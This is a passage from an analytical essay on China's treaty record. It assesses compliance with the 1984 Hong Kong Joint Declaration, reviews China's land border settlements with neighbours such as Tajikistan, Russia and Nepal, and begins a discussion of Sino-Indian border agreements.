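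The unresolved questions are the ones Xi's sentence left open in 2015. Vietnam has long wanted the code to cover the Paracels, where China denies that any dispute exists. A code that covered only the Spratlys would not limit what China builds next at Antelope Reef.

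## The Joint Declaration on Hong Kong

In the Joint Declaration of 1984, Britain agreed to hand Hong Kong to China on July 1, 1997, and China set out how it would govern the city for the next 50 years. These terms are much more detailed than anything Xi said about the Spratlys, so Premise 1 is easy to establish. The dispute is mostly about what China did afterwards and whether Britain may object.

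### The treaty

*The Legal Regime of Hong Kong After 1997* notes that Britain acquired Hong Kong in the nineteenth century under what China calls "unequal treaties" imposed by force. Britain's 99-year lease on most of the land would end in 1997, and Beijing refused to extend British rule. Prime Ministers Margaret Thatcher and Zhao Ziyang signed the Joint Declaration on December 19, 1984. It entered into force on May 27, 1985, and both governments registered it with the United Nations on June 12, according to the Hong Kong Yearbook's *Joint Declaration*. Registration doesn't turn a document into a treaty, but China would have had little reason to register a mere statement of its own policy jointly with Britain.

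The British government regarded the whole agreement, including its annexes, as legally binding. A draft of its 1984 White Paper, in HKinTexts' *INTRODUCTION TO THE AGREEMENT*, calls such an agreement "the highest possible form of bilateral commitment between sovereign states".

Article 3 lists twelve Chinese policies for Hong Kong. In the last, China undertakes to write the other eleven into a Basic Law for the city and keep them unchanged for 50 years, until mid-2047. Annex I expands on the policies in fourteen sections, on subjects from courts to shipping. In article 7, Britain and China agree to implement all of this.

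The Joint Declaration has no clause that sends disputes to a court or an arbitrator. A Joint Liaison Group of British and Chinese diplomats discussed how to carry out the treaty, but it had no power to issue rulings and closed at the start of 2000. The International Court of Justice could hear a case only if both governments agreed, because China does not accept its compulsory jurisdiction. The treaty has therefore produced no rulings like those of the WTO panels or the 2016 award on the South China Sea.

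Britain was also in a weak position because it carried out its main obligation, returning Hong Kong, all at once in 1997, while China's obligations run for 50 years. By the time Britain had grounds for complaint, it had little left to suspend in response.

### Elections without universal suffrage

China promised Hong Kong a "high degree of autonomy" in everything except foreign affairs and defence. *The Joint Declaration*, as published online by the Hong Kong government's Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau, includes in that autonomy "executive, legislative and independent judicial power, including that of final adjudication". China also promised to protect freedoms by law, including those of speech, the press, assembly, association and religious belief. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), the main UN treaty on those freedoms, would stay in force as it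 applied to Hong Kong.

China promised less democracy in Hong Kong than people often suppose. Under the Joint Declaration, the legislature would be elected, and Beijing would appoint the chief executive, who heads the city's government, on the basis of "elections or consultations to be held locally". Neither clause requires one person, one vote. When the two sides signed, Hong Kong's legislature had no elected members, and Britain had entered a reservation to the ICCPR so that it would not have to create an elected legislature there.

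Universal suffrage appears only in the Basic Law, which China's parliament, the National People's Congress, passed in 1990. Articles 45 and 68 make it the "ultimate aim" for choosing the chief executive and all members of the legislature, but set no date. Because the Basic Law is a Chinese statute and not an agreement with Britain, critics who say that China promised Hong Kong full democracy in 1984 are mistaken about the treaty. Stokes avoided this error by referring only to a partly elected government.

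A 1993 remark by Lu Ping, then Beijing's senior official for Hong Kong, is better evidence of a political pledge. He told the People's Daily that the later development of democracy in the city would fall entirely within Hong Kong's autonomy.

On August 31, 2014, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decided that all Hong Kong voters could choose the chief executive in 2017, but only from two or three candidates, each backed by more than half of a nominating committee. The nominating committee would resemble the existing 1,200-member body that chose the chief executive, in which Beijing's supporters had a secure majority. Protesters occupied main roads for 79 days, and in June 2015 Hong Kong's legislature voted the plan down, so the old system stayed.

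Britain was right not to call the decision a breach, because the treaty would have allowed Beijing to hold consultations instead of an election. The Basic Law does require a nominating committee, but it also says that the committee should be "broadly representative" and follow democratic procedures. The decision is very hard to reconcile with what Lu Ping had said, and it seems to circumvent the Basic Law's aim.

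### The booksellers

Five men connected with Causeway Bay Books, a Hong Kong shop that sold gossipy books about China's leaders, disappeared between October and December 2015 and later turned up in custody on the mainland. Four had disappeared in Thailand or on the mainland. The fifth, a British citizen called Lee Bo, was last seen in Hong Kong, where immigration officials had no record of him leaving.

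In February 2016 Britain found a serious breach of the Joint Declaration, its first such finding since the handover. If mainland agents seized Lee, this was a very clear breach, because Hong Kong's government alone is responsible for public order in the city. Lee said that he had gone to the mainland voluntarily. Another of the five, Lam Wing-kee, returned to Hong Kong in June 2016 and said Lee had told him he was taken against his will, which Lee denied. Because there is no immigration record of Lee leaving Hong Kong, an abduction seems much more likely, but nobody has proved it.

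The date of this finding counts against Stokes's view that China was insincere in 1984. Britain reported on Hong Kong every six months but did not find a breach until more than eighteen years after the handover. That delay fits China changing its mind later better than it fits a plan to cheat from the beginning.

### The 2020 National Security Law

Article 23 of the Basic Law requires Hong Kong to pass laws "on its own" against treason, secession, sedition and subversion. The Hong Kong government tried to do so in 2003 but gave up after hundreds of thousands of people marched. In 2019 even larger crowds protested against a bill that would have allowed extradition to the mainland. Some protesters broke into the legislature and threw petrol bombs, and the police eventually arrested more than 10,000 people.

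On June 30, 2020, the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress passed the National Security Law and applied it to Hong Kong the same day, without a vote in the city's legislature. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, with sentences of up to life imprisonment.

The 2020 National Security Law also changed how Hong Kong's courts handle national security cases. The chief executive designates the judges who may hear them. The justice secretary can replace the jury with three judges, and a defendant gets bail only by persuading the judge that there will be no further threat to national security. The chief executive's certificate on whether a matter involves national security binds the court. A mainland security office in the city is outside the jurisdiction of Hong Kong's courts and can take over certain cases. In 2021 Hong Kong's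 Court of Final Appeal held that it had no power to review whether the law was compatible with the Basic Law or the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

Officials had said the law would affect only a handful of criminals. By June 2025 the police had arrested 332 people for national security offences and the courts had convicted at least 165, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025. Those convicted include 45 politicians and activists who organised or took part in an unofficial primary election. They planned to win a majority in the legislature and vote down the budget to force concessions from the government, and the court treated this as conspiracy to commit subversion.

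### The 2021 electoral overhaul

The Standing Committee rewrote the electoral rules in March 2021. Before then, voters in geographical districts chose 35 of the 70 legislators. Most voters also had a say in five further seats, for which district councillors nominated the candidates. The overhaul enlarged the legislature to 90 seats and cut the directly elected seats to 20, or 22 per cent. Professional and business groups choose 30 members, and an Election Committee controlled by Beijing's supporters chooses the other 40.

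After a check by the national security police, every candidate now also needs the approval of a vetting committee, whose decisions nobody can challenge in court. In the election of December 2025, 1,458 Election Committee members chose 40 legislators, while about 1.32 million ordinary voters chose 20. No pro-democracy candidate stood. The Democratic Party, once the largest opposition party, voted to disband a week later.

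The Hong Kong government describes this as "a democratic electoral system that suits HKSAR's actual circumstances" in a statement quoted by biglychee (2026) in *Your six-monthly grievance-filled press release*. The legislature does not approve every government bill. In September 2025 it rejected one on same-sex partnerships by 71 votes to 14.

China has circumvented the clause on elections unusually thoroughly, and a tribunal might well call this a breach. Every member of the legislature is elected by someone, and the treaty sets no minimum number of popularly elected seats. But the vetting of candidates weakens China's case more than the seat count does, because few people would call a contest an election if officials had first removed the opposition.

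### The 2024 ordinance and Jimmy Lai

In March 2024 Hong Kong's legislature unanimously passed the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance, which added offences to those in the 2020 law and raised the penalties for sedition. Critics can't say Beijing imposed the ordinance, since the city enacted it itself, as article 23 requires, but they object to how officials use it. By the end of 2025 the police had arrested at least 40 people under it and charged ten. A court sentenced a 19-year-old to a year in prison for making and promoting online videos for a self-declared parliament in exile. After a fire killed at least 168 people in the Tai Po district in November 2025, police arrested a student for alleged sedition. The student had been handing out flyers calling for an independent inquiry.

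Jimmy Lai's case has drawn more attention than any other. Lai is a British citizen who founded Apple Daily, a pro-democracy newspaper that closed in 2021 after police froze its assets. His trial lasted 156 days and ended in December 2025, when three designated judges convicted him of two counts of conspiring to collude with foreign forces and one of conspiring to publish seditious material. In an 855-page judgment, they said Lai "was not on trial for his political views" and used his conduct before the 2020 law only as background. But they held that an indirect or implied request for foreign sanctions can amount to collusion, even if no sanctions follow. They found 17 of the 161 Apple Daily articles before them seditious, under an offence that dates from British rule and that prosecutors had not used for about half a century before 2020.

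An earlier episode in the case shows that the courts can do little when Beijing objects. In November 2022 the Court of Final Appeal let Lai hire a London barrister. The chief executive asked Beijing to intervene. A month later the Standing Committee ruled that courts need the chief executive's certificate before admitting a foreign lawyer in such a case, and the barrister never appeared at the trial.

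In February 2026 the court sentenced Lai, who was 78, to 20 years in prison. He has chosen not to appeal, according to the Hong Kong government's news service on December 6. The government has applied to confiscate more than HK$120 million of his assets, arguing that this would cut off money for further crimes (The Straits Times, *Hong Kong court hears government’s bid to seize millions in assets*, 2026). His lawyer replied that confiscation would punish him a second time, and the judges put off their ruling by up to six months (The News International, *Jimmy Lai asset seizure gets postponed*, 2026). Joshua Wong, one of the leaders of the 2014 protests, is appealing a ten-year sentence for a second national security conviction (ABC News, *Joshua Wong appeals his 10-year prison term in Hong Kong*, 2026).

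### What Britain has found

After the bookseller finding, Britain found three more breaches in less than nine months: the National Security Law, the rules Beijing issued in November 2020 that let the Hong Kong government expel four opposition legislators, and the electoral overhaul. On March 13, 2021, Foreign Secretary Dominic Raab added that Britain now considered China to be in a state of ongoing non-compliance.

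Unlike the others, this last finding concerns a continuing breach. The security law and the electoral rules are still in force, so in Britain's view China will remain in breach until it repeals or changes them. A breach such as an abduction, by contrast, is over once it has happened, even if its effects last.

Britain has not changed its position since. On October 22 it published its latest six-monthly report, which covers January to June 2026. In a November 6 answer, recorded in the UK Parliament's *Sino-British Joint Declaration* (2026), a minister said that China "remains in an ongoing state of non-compliance" and that a colleague had raised Britain's concerns in Hong Kong the week before.

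China in turn accuses Britain of breaking its word by opening a visa route for Hong Kong residents. In 1984 Britain gave China a memorandum saying that many of them could keep a form of British nationality that would not confer "the right of abode in the United Kingdom". The visa route, which opened in January 2021, offers these people a path to settlement, and by September 2025 Britain had granted more than 230,000 visas. Britain answers that the nationality itself still gives no right of abode and that Britain may grant visas to whomever it likes. That is a respectable legal answer, though the visa route also looks a bit like circumvention.

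### Is the treaty only a historical document?

On June 30, 2017, the day before the twentieth anniversary of the handover, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lu Kang said the Joint Declaration was a "historical document" that had no practical significance and did not bind the central government in its management of Hong Kong. In 2014, a Chinese diplomat in London had told the chairman of a British parliamentary committee that the treaty covered only the years up to 1997.

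The claim that the treaty expired on the day of the handover is very hard to defend, because China agreed in it to keep its policies unchanged for 50 years from 1997. China's best argument is that article 3 could be read as a description of Chinese policy rather than a promise, since the Chinese government "declares" its own policies there and Britain makes a separate declaration in article 2. But in article 7 both governments agree to implement the declarations, which leaves little room for that reading. Roda Mushkat, an international lawyer who taught in Hong Kong for many years, concluded in *One Country, Two International Legal Personalities* (1997) that the treaty was binding.

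### Does Britain have a right to object?

Chinese officials now rely more on a second argument, that the Joint Declaration gives Britain no right to interfere. The Chinese Embassy in the UK said in *Embassy Spokesperson on the UK’s Six-monthly Report on Hong Kong* (2026) that the declaration "is essentially about China’s resumption of the exercise of sovereignty". Replying to the October report, the HKSAR Government (2026) said that Britain has no "right of supervision" over the city and that Hong Kong is purely China's internal affair.

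China is right that Britain has no power to inspect, veto or administer anything in Hong Kong, and Britain does not claim any. But a party to a treaty doesn't need a supervisory role to complain that the other party is breaking it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, dealt with a similar argument in 1923, in a dispute between Britain and France over nationality decrees in Tunis and Morocco. It held that an otherwise domestic matter is no longer purely domestic once a state has accepted obligations to other states about it. China accepted obligations to Britain about Hong Kong's courts and freedoms, so Britain may raise them.

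### Is security outside the treaty?

Every state may pass laws to protect its own security, and China's third and most serious argument is that it never gave up that right over Hong Kong. The Hong Kong government adds that rights are not absolute, and that the ICCPR allows restrictions necessary for national security. It also points out that British police arrested nearly 4,000 people under security and counter-terrorism laws in the period to June 2026, mostly for supporting a banned organisation.

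Lawyers disagree about whether Beijing had the power to legislate on national security for Hong Kong. Albert Chen of the University of Hong Kong, for many years a member of the committee that advises Beijing on the Basic Law, has argued that the central authorities kept that power. The Hong Kong Bar Association questioned this in May 2020, noting that Beijing may apply national laws to the city only on matters outside its autonomy, and that article 23 of the Basic Law requires Hong Kong to write national security laws itself. The Joint Declaration seems to support the Bar's view. China reserved only foreign affairs and defence, and Annex I lists the sources of Hong Kong law without mentioning criminal statutes from Beijing. Still, a government could understandably think that a campaign for secession concerns more than local public order.

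Even if Chen is right that Beijing was entitled to pass a security law, that law had to respect the freedoms and independent courts Beijing had promised. Carole Petersen's *The Disappearing Firewall* (2020) argues that the law broke down the legal separation from the mainland that other countries had relied on when they signed agreements with Hong Kong. In July 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the ICCPR, called on Hong Kong to repeal the law. Restrictions under the ICCPR must be necessary and proportionate, and it is hard to see how arresting a student over flyers about a fire could meet that test. The British arrests may well be open to the same criticism, but Britain made no promise to China about them.

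### Breach, repudiation or a rival reading

China's position includes a rival reading of the treaty, a repudiation of it and a breach. China reads the treaty as allowing Beijing to legislate on security, and some competent lawyers agree. Lu Kang repudiated the treaty in 2017 when he said that it did not bind the central government. The newer claim that Britain has no say is also a repudiation in the sense used here, though officials present it as an interpretation. China and the Hong Kong authorities have breached the treaty by their actions on speech and assembly, whichever of these arguments officials use to defend them.

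Beijing has not repudiated the policies themselves. It says that "One Country, Two Systems", its name for the arrangement in article 3, is working well, and Xi said in 2022 that there was no reason to change it. But Beijing objects when Britain asks whether it is following the policies, and it has stopped following several of them.

### The treaty clause by clause

The table scores the main clauses as they stood in late 2026.

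| Clause | What China promised | What has happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Hong Kong keeps its own freely convertible dollar | The city issues the currency, ties it to the US dollar and has no exchange controls | Kept |
| Customs territory | Hong Kong remains a free port and a separate customs territory | It has its own seat at the WTO and makes its own trade decisions | Kept |
| Taxation | Hong Kong keeps its own finances, and Beijing levies no taxes there | The city sets its own budget and sends no tax revenue to Beijing | Kept |
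| Courts | Independent judicial power, with final appeal in Hong Kong | Commercial and ordinary criminal courts work as before; the executive and Beijing have special powers in security cases | Partly kept |
| Speech | Freedom of speech and of the press, protected by law | Courts have jailed people for articles, slogans and online videos | Broken |
| Assembly | Freedom of assembly and demonstration | A few small protests take place under police watch; the mass marches have stopped | Broken |
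| Elections: legislature | A legislature constituted by elections | Officials vet every candidate, and voters directly choose 20 of 90 members | Partly kept |
| Elections: chief executive | Appointment after elections or local consultations | A committee selected John Lee, the only candidate, in 2022 | Kept |

Some of these scores are debatable. A stricter critic would score the promise of an elected legislature as broken, since elections mean very little without an opposition. The promise about the chief executive is scored as kept mainly because China had promised so little.

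The courts were the hardest to score. The UK Foreign Office reports no evidence of executive interference in cases unrelated to national security, and some judges and juries have decided against the authorities in politically sensitive cases. In March 2025 the Court of Final Appeal overturned the convictions of three organisers of Hong Kong's annual Tiananmen vigil, partly because prosecutors had relied on a heavily redacted police report. That September a jury acquitted all seven defendants of a bombing conspiracy but convicted three of them of a lesser charge. However, ten foreign judges have left the Court of Final Appeal since June 2020, leaving six at the end of 2025.

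### What a single verdict hides

China broke the Joint Declaration, but that conclusion alone leaves out the top three rows of the table. Hong Kong's trade and banking depend on what those rows cover, and much of Annex I deals with similar subjects.

A dispute with the United States has tested the customs clause. In 2020 Washington decided that goods from Hong Kong had to be labelled "China". Hong Kong complained to the WTO in its own name, which it could not have done if Beijing had absorbed it into China's customs system. A panel ruled in Hong Kong's favour in December 2022, but the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members, so the case is stalled.

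The same British report that finds ongoing non-compliance also concludes that Hong Kong retains a high degree of autonomy in economic, monetary and financial matters. The campaign group Hong Kong Watch called that conclusion concerning in *UK Foreign Office publishes latest six-monthly report on Hong Kong*. The concern has some basis. When the Hong Kong company CK Hutchison tried to sell its overseas ports, the sale needed approval from mainland regulators, and press reports in 2025 said that a Chinese state shipping company wanted a veto or similar powers as part of the deal. A security law that makes it risky to publish bad news about mainland firms probably also harms Hong Kong as a financial centre. But Hong Kong still has the separate currency, customs border and tax system that the treaty promised.

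Counting rows and concluding that China kept half of its promises would be just as misleading, because some promises matter more than others, and which ones matter most depends on the person. A bank that moves money through Hong Kong has received nearly everything the treaty offered it, but Jimmy Lai has not.

China kept the clauses that earn money for both the mainland and the city, and broke the ones that protected people who might organise against the Communist Party. Critics who use Hong Kong as evidence about a future agreement should say which clause that agreement resembles. The economic clauses run until 2047, more than twenty years from now, so China's record on them could still change.

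## Land border settlements since 1960

China has land borders with fourteen countries and has settled twelve of them. The borders with India and Bhutan remain unsettled. Critics' lists of broken promises mostly omit the settlements, while Yu includes the border with India. Keeping a border treaty means continuing to respect the boundary it fixes, and six of China's settlements are now more than sixty years old.

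China and its neighbor usually agree on principles first, then sign a treaty that describes the border. Surveyors place markers along it, and a protocol records the markers' positions. M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, notes in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005) that some of China's border texts run to hundreds of pages. That makes them far more precise than most of the commitments on the critics' lists.

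The table uses Fravel's figures and gives the years of the main agreements.

| Neighbour | Agreements | Contested area (sq km) | What China received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burma (Myanmar) | 1960 | 1,909 | 18 per cent |
| Nepal | 1960, 1961 | 2,476, plus Mount Everest | 6 per cent, and half of Everest |
| North Korea | 1962 | 1,165 | 40 per cent of a crater lake, but none of the other land |
| Mongolia | 1962 | 16,808 | 29 per cent |
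| Pakistan | 1963 | 8,806, plus the mountain K2 | 60 per cent, but China handed over 1,942 sq km |
| Afghanistan | 1963 | about 7,381 | Nothing |
| Laos | 1991 | 18 | Reportedly 50 per cent |
| Russia, eastern border | 1991, with the Soviet Union | about 1,000 | 52 per cent of the river islands |
| Russia, western border | 1994 | No figure | The existing line of control became the border |
| Kazakhstan | 1994, 1997, 1998 | 2,420 | About 22 per cent |
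| Kyrgyzstan | 1996, 1999 | 3,656 | About 32 per cent |
| Vietnam | 1999 | 227 | 50 per cent |
| Tajikistan | 1999, 2002 | 28,430 | 4 per cent of the Pamir mountains, and half of the rest |
| Russia, two strategic islands | 2004 | 408 | Half |

These areas add up to about 75,000 square kilometres, of which China ended up with roughly a fifth. Tajikistan and Mongolia account for 60 per cent of the total. The total also overstates how much China gave up, because its neighbours already controlled much of this land, such as the Pamirs and Afghanistan's Wakhan corridor, and China gave up only a claim there.

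A government can also look generous by asking for too much at the start, but this doesn't explain China's biggest concession, in the Pamirs, which Chinese governments had claimed since the late nineteenth century.

### How Fravel counted

Fravel found that China had taken part in 23 territorial disputes since 1949. It offered substantial compromises in 17 and settled 17, with 15 disputes in both groups. Those 15 are the 14 in the table and one over a small island in the Gulf of Tonkin, which China transferred to North Vietnam in 1957. The other two settlements were over Hong Kong and Macao, which Britain and Portugal returned without any Chinese compromise over territory. China also offered compromises to India and Bhutan, but these did not produce a settlement.

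In this dataset, a dispute exists when two or more states claim the same piece of land, including islands but not maritime zones. A compromise is an offer to divide the contested land or drop a claim.

In *Power Shifts and Escalation*, Fravel (2008) found that China used force in six of the 23 disputes, those over Taiwan, the Paracels, the Spratlys and the land borders with India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam. He counted occupying land, blockades, raids, clashes and wars as force, but left out incidents involving less than a battalion, usually several hundred soldiers, unless China seized territory. He estimated that China used force to take less than 3 per cent of all the land it has contested.

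Some of these choices favour China. The Russian border counts as three disputes, so "17 of 23" makes the record look somewhat broader than it is. Fravel also excluded China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam because he judged that it was meant to deter Soviet and Vietnamese expansion in the region, not to gain land. This does not change the total of six, because Vietnam is already on the list for Chinese assaults on the same border in the 1980s. The battalion threshold matters more here, because it excludes smaller actions, such as a border patrol moving a fence by fifty metres.

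### Tajikistan

When the Soviet Union broke up, Tajikistan inherited a border that neither Tsarist nor Soviet diplomats had settled with China. Beijing claimed about 28,500 square kilometres, a fifth of the new country. Tajikistan gave up 200 square kilometres in a 1999 agreement, and a second agreement in 2002 raised the total to 1,122, according to Gregory Gleason. Tajikistan's parliament ratified the settlement on January 12, 2011.

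China received about 4 per cent of the land it had asked Tajikistan for. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Tajikistan Cedes Disputed Land to China* puts Tajikistan's loss at about 0.8 per cent of its territory. The Tajik government had feared losing far more, and its foreign minister called the outcome a great victory.

According to IWPR's *Tajiks Trade Land for Friendship with China*, two members of Tajikistan's parliament voted against ratifying the deal, and critics said it violated the constitution, which makes the national territory inviolable. A resident of the border region thought the land was payment for Chinese loans. Sukhrob Sharipov, who ran a research institute attached to the president's office, defended the deal, saying a small country could not ignore Chinese pressure the way the Soviet Union had.

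Tajikistan agreed to its border treaty with China under some pressure, so the bargain may not have been fair, but that is separate from whether China has kept it. The Moscow Times' *China, Tajikistan Sign Border Agreement* (2011) reported that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the treaty was "thoroughly resolving the boundary issue". After that statement, any new Chinese claim in the Pamirs would plainly break China's word.

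### Bolshoy Ussuriysky

Bolshoy Ussuriysky, which China calls Heixiazi, is an island where the Amur and Ussuri rivers meet. It lies next to Khabarovsk, a Russian city of more than 600,000 people. The Soviet Union took the island in 1929, and China began trying to recover it through negotiation in 1964, according to Meduza (2018).

Russia agreed on October 14, 2004, to divide Bolshoy Ussuriysky island with China, and both countries' legislatures ratified the deal the next year, according to Defense.info's *Russian Geopolitical Challenges* (2025). China would get about half of the island and all of Tarabarov, a smaller island beside it. The foreign ministers signed a protocol on the border markers in July 2008. In October, Chinese soldiers began patrolling the 174 square kilometres that Russia had returned, China Daily (2008) reported.

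Chinese and Russian newspapers both reported in 2008 that 174 square kilometres were going to China. AsiaNews' *Moscow and Beijing agree on borders after 80 years* gives the contested area as 327 square kilometres, so China received about 53 per cent. Fravel's figure of 408 also includes Abagaitu, an island in another river. Russia's state news agency Sputnik has since given 174 square kilometres as the size of the Russian part instead, which looks like a mix-up.

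China gained more here than in the Pamirs, because Russia gave up land it had held for almost eighty years. But China also accepted that the rest of the island, nearest to Khabarovsk, belongs to Russia.

### Has China reopened a settled line?

A border settlement is durable if, once it is in force, neither state tries to move the line without the other's consent. A state could try this by using force, renewing its claim, or building or patrolling on the other state's side.

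In a 2020 article for The Washington Post, Fravel wrote that Beijing had not reopened any of its compromises or gone back on any agreed line, and that China had not been in an armed conflict or crisis with any neighbour after settling with it. He was writing after the US secretary of state had accused China of having disputes with nearly all its neighbours.

The last statement is slightly too strong, though China's record on the use of force is still very good. In a footnote to the 2005 article, Fravel mentioned an exception, a series of clashes on the Burmese border during the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that began in China in 1966. The clashes involved Burmese communist insurgents, and Fravel does not describe them as a fight over where the border ran. China did fight the Soviet Union in 1969 and Vietnam in the 1980s over land listed in the table, but both settlements came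 later.

Territorial claims are harder to assess, because nationalists in many countries talk about lost territory. In 1964 Mao Zedong told Japanese visitors that China had yet to settle its account with Moscow for land the tsars had taken. According to Lukin (2013), Mao said this to put pressure on Soviet negotiators, and Chinese officials never demanded the millions of square kilometres involved. In June 2025, The New York Times reported on a leaked planning document in which Russia's security service, the FSB, suspected Chinese academics of preparing the ground for claims in the Russian Far East. The document is evidence of Russian mistrust, and the Chinese government would at some point have to state a claim if it wanted to renew one.

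### The 2023 map

China may have claimed all of Bolshoy Ussuriysky on August 28, 2023, when its Ministry of Natural Resources released a new standard map of the country. The map showed the whole island as Chinese, including the half that belongs to Russia.

Washington Examiner's *China claims Russian territory and Moscow blinks* treats China's 2023 map as a territorial claim that contravenes its agreements with Russia. Global Voices (2023) also calls it a breach, but adds that earlier versions of the map had shown the island in the same way. Mind.ua's *China marks part of Russian territory as Chinese on new maps* says the 2023 map was the first to do so. The difference matters because a new border would suggest a deliberate decision in Beijing, while an old one could be an uncorrected error. Experts quoted in The EurAsian Times' *Mistake Or Malice?* thought it might be a mistake.

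Russia's Foreign Ministry replied that both countries regarded the border question as finally resolved and cited the 2005 ratification. RBC-Ukraine called this response muted and noted that Dmitry Medvedev, who had threatened nuclear war over Russia's territorial integrity, did not comment. The observation is fair, although a Ukrainian outlet has good reason to welcome Moscow's embarrassment. Russia had come to depend heavily on China since invading Ukraine in 2022 and had little wish for a quarrel.

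The International Court of Justice held in 1986, in a case between Burkina Faso and Mali, that a map alone does not create title to territory. Still, a ministry that publishes a national map contradicting a treaty has at least been careless about a commitment, and a neighbour could reasonably ask for a correction.

China's conduct on the island since then has been consistent with the treaty rather than the map. In a May 2024 joint statement circulated by the United Nations (2024), Xi and Vladimir Putin promised to develop the island jointly, with "respect for national sovereignty". On October 30, 2026 the Chinese border city of Fuyuan announced that it had finished building a road checkpoint. The regional news site DV-ROSS reports that the checkpoint is on the Chinese part of the island and has a passport hall with facial recognition. China would be unlikely to build a border checkpoint in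 the middle of the island if it meant to claim all of it. The matching Russian post should open in 2028, and EastRussia reported on November 24 that its access road was 70 per cent complete.

The same map also annoyed Nepal because it showed Lipulekh, Kalapani and Limpiyadhura, which Nepal disputes with India, as Indian. Nepal was not objecting to any Chinese claim on its land.

### Nepal's Humla district

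The best evidence that China has crossed a settled border comes from Humla, a district in north-west Nepal, next to Tibet. In 2020 local politicians said that China had put up buildings in Nepal. Nepal's Foreign Ministry checked its survey records and said the buildings were in China. The following year a new Nepali government sent a team to investigate, but did not publish the team's report.

The BBC obtained a copy and described it in February 2022. The investigators agreed that the buildings stood on the Chinese side. But they found that Chinese security forces had restricted religious activities and grazing on the Nepali side, that China was putting a fence around a border pillar, and that it had tried to build a canal and a road inside Nepal. The Chinese embassy denied any encroachment.

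If the investigators were right, China committed a small breach of its settlement with Nepal. The report does not show that China wants Humla, which it has never formally claimed. Chinese border forces worry about Tibetans crossing into Nepal, and officers on the spot may have cared more about stopping them than about the exact position of a pillar, which would explain the breach but not excuse it. Fravel's statement about agreed lines would then describe what Beijing claims more reliably than everything its patrols do.

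### Why the record may flatter China

Fravel argues that China's leaders compromised mostly when they faced unrest at home, as after the 1959 revolt in Tibet, and wanted their neighbours' help. A sceptic could conclude that a secure and powerful China will be less willing to compromise. Xi has taken a harder line, saying in 2018 that "any inch of territory passed down from ancestors cannot be lost". China has settled no territorial disputes since 2004, and the six that remain are the same six as in Fravel's 2005 article.

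This is a good reason not to expect more compromises, but a weaker reason to expect China to undo the old ones. China was poor when it settled with Burma and Mongolia, and has since become one of the two strongest states in the world. If it had kept to those borders only because it was weak, it could have reopened them at any time in the last twenty years. Instead it continued marking the border with Tajikistan and opened talks with Russia about a shared road.

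China's settled land borders are weak evidence of what it would do if keeping its word harmed its interests. Most of the ground it gave up in the Pamirs is barren and uninhabited, so Beijing loses almost nothing by leaving it alone. A quiet border also lets China station fewer troops there and tax more trade. Fravel notes that the remaining disputes concern the territory China values most.

China did give up valuable land in some settlements. Burma received a strategic highway, Nepal kept most of the contested grazing land and mountain passes, and Russia kept half of an island beside its largest city in the Far East. Barren land can also be valuable to Beijing, which has built runways in the Spratlys.

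China may also break these agreements more often than anyone reports. Tajikistan owes China money, and Nepal did not publish its findings about Humla. Even Russia responded to the 2023 map by insisting there was no problem. The public record almost certainly misses some small incidents in remote valleys where the only witnesses are herders who sell their goods in Tibet.

A large encroachment would be hard to hide even if a weak neighbour stayed silent, because satellites photograph these borders and foreign researchers study the images. Vietnam is also a useful check, since it fought China on land within living memory and often protests about the South China Sea. Its government publicly objected to the maritime claims in China's 2023 map, and would have had little reason to stay quiet if China had also moved the land border the two countries agreed in 1999.

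## Sino-Indian border agreements and the 2020 Galwan clash

Yu lists border agreements with India among China's broken promises. These are standstill agreements, in which two states that disagree about where their border runs promise to behave in certain ways along it until they settle the dispute.

China and India fought a war in 1962, and their forces have since faced each other across the Line of Actual Control. The line runs about 3,500 kilometres and roughly follows the positions they held when the war ended. India claims Aksai Chin, a high desert that China holds at the western end, and China claims most of Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state at the eastern end.

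### Why a standstill is harder to keep

Once a border has been settled and surveyed, a state can mostly comply by leaving the line alone. Under a standstill agreement, however, both sides keep their claims. A patrol, a road or a herd of goats on the disputed ground may strengthen a claim, so each government is tempted to go slightly further every year.

Suppose two farmers dispute a strip of meadow and agree to stay on their own sides of "the line as it stands today". One thinks the line follows a ditch, and the other thinks it follows a hedge forty metres away. Both can graze their cows between the two while honestly believing they are keeping the agreement, and each will accuse the other of cheating. A surveyor could end the argument, but both farmers may avoid calling one for fear of losing the strip.

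### The working clauses

China and India have signed four main agreements on conduct along the Line of Actual Control, all of them binding treaties. They are the *Agreement on the Maintenance of Peace and Tranquility* (1993), a 1996 agreement on military confidence-building, a 2005 protocol, and the *Border Defence Cooperation* agreement, signed in October 2013. The Chinese Foreign Ministry has published the 1993 text, and India's Ministry of External Affairs has published the 2005 and 2013 texts.

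| Subject | Agreement | What both sides must do | Does it depend on where the line runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line | 1993 | Stay on their own side, and pull back at once if cautioned | Entirely |
| Forces | 1993 | Keep troops near the line to a "minimum level" that suits friendly relations | Slightly |
| Firearms | 1996 | Not open fire, set off blasts or hunt with guns within two kilometres of the line | Slightly |
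| Exercises | 1996, 2005 | Avoid exercises of more than about 15,000 troops close to the line, and give 15 days' notice of any with more than about 5,000 | Slightly |
| Face-offs | 2005 | Stop what they are doing, return to base, use no force and put up no signs | No |
| Patrols | 2013 | Not follow the other side's patrols where the two sides disagree about the line | Only in deciding where it applies |

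The ban on gunfire is much easier to check than the commitment to keep troops to a "minimum level", which has no number attached. The 1993 agreement left troop ceilings and the means of verification to later talks, and the two governments have never announced any ceilings.

The 2013 agreement followed a stand-off that spring, when a Chinese platoon camped for three weeks on the Depsang Plains, at the northern end of Aksai Chin. According to Deccan Herald, both governments blamed such intrusions on their different ideas of where the line ran. The patrol clause seems to have helped somewhat at first. Arun Jaitley, then India's defence minister, told the lower house of parliament that Chinese troops had broken it once since the signing, by tailing an Indian patrol on June 2, 2014.

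### The unfinished exchange of maps

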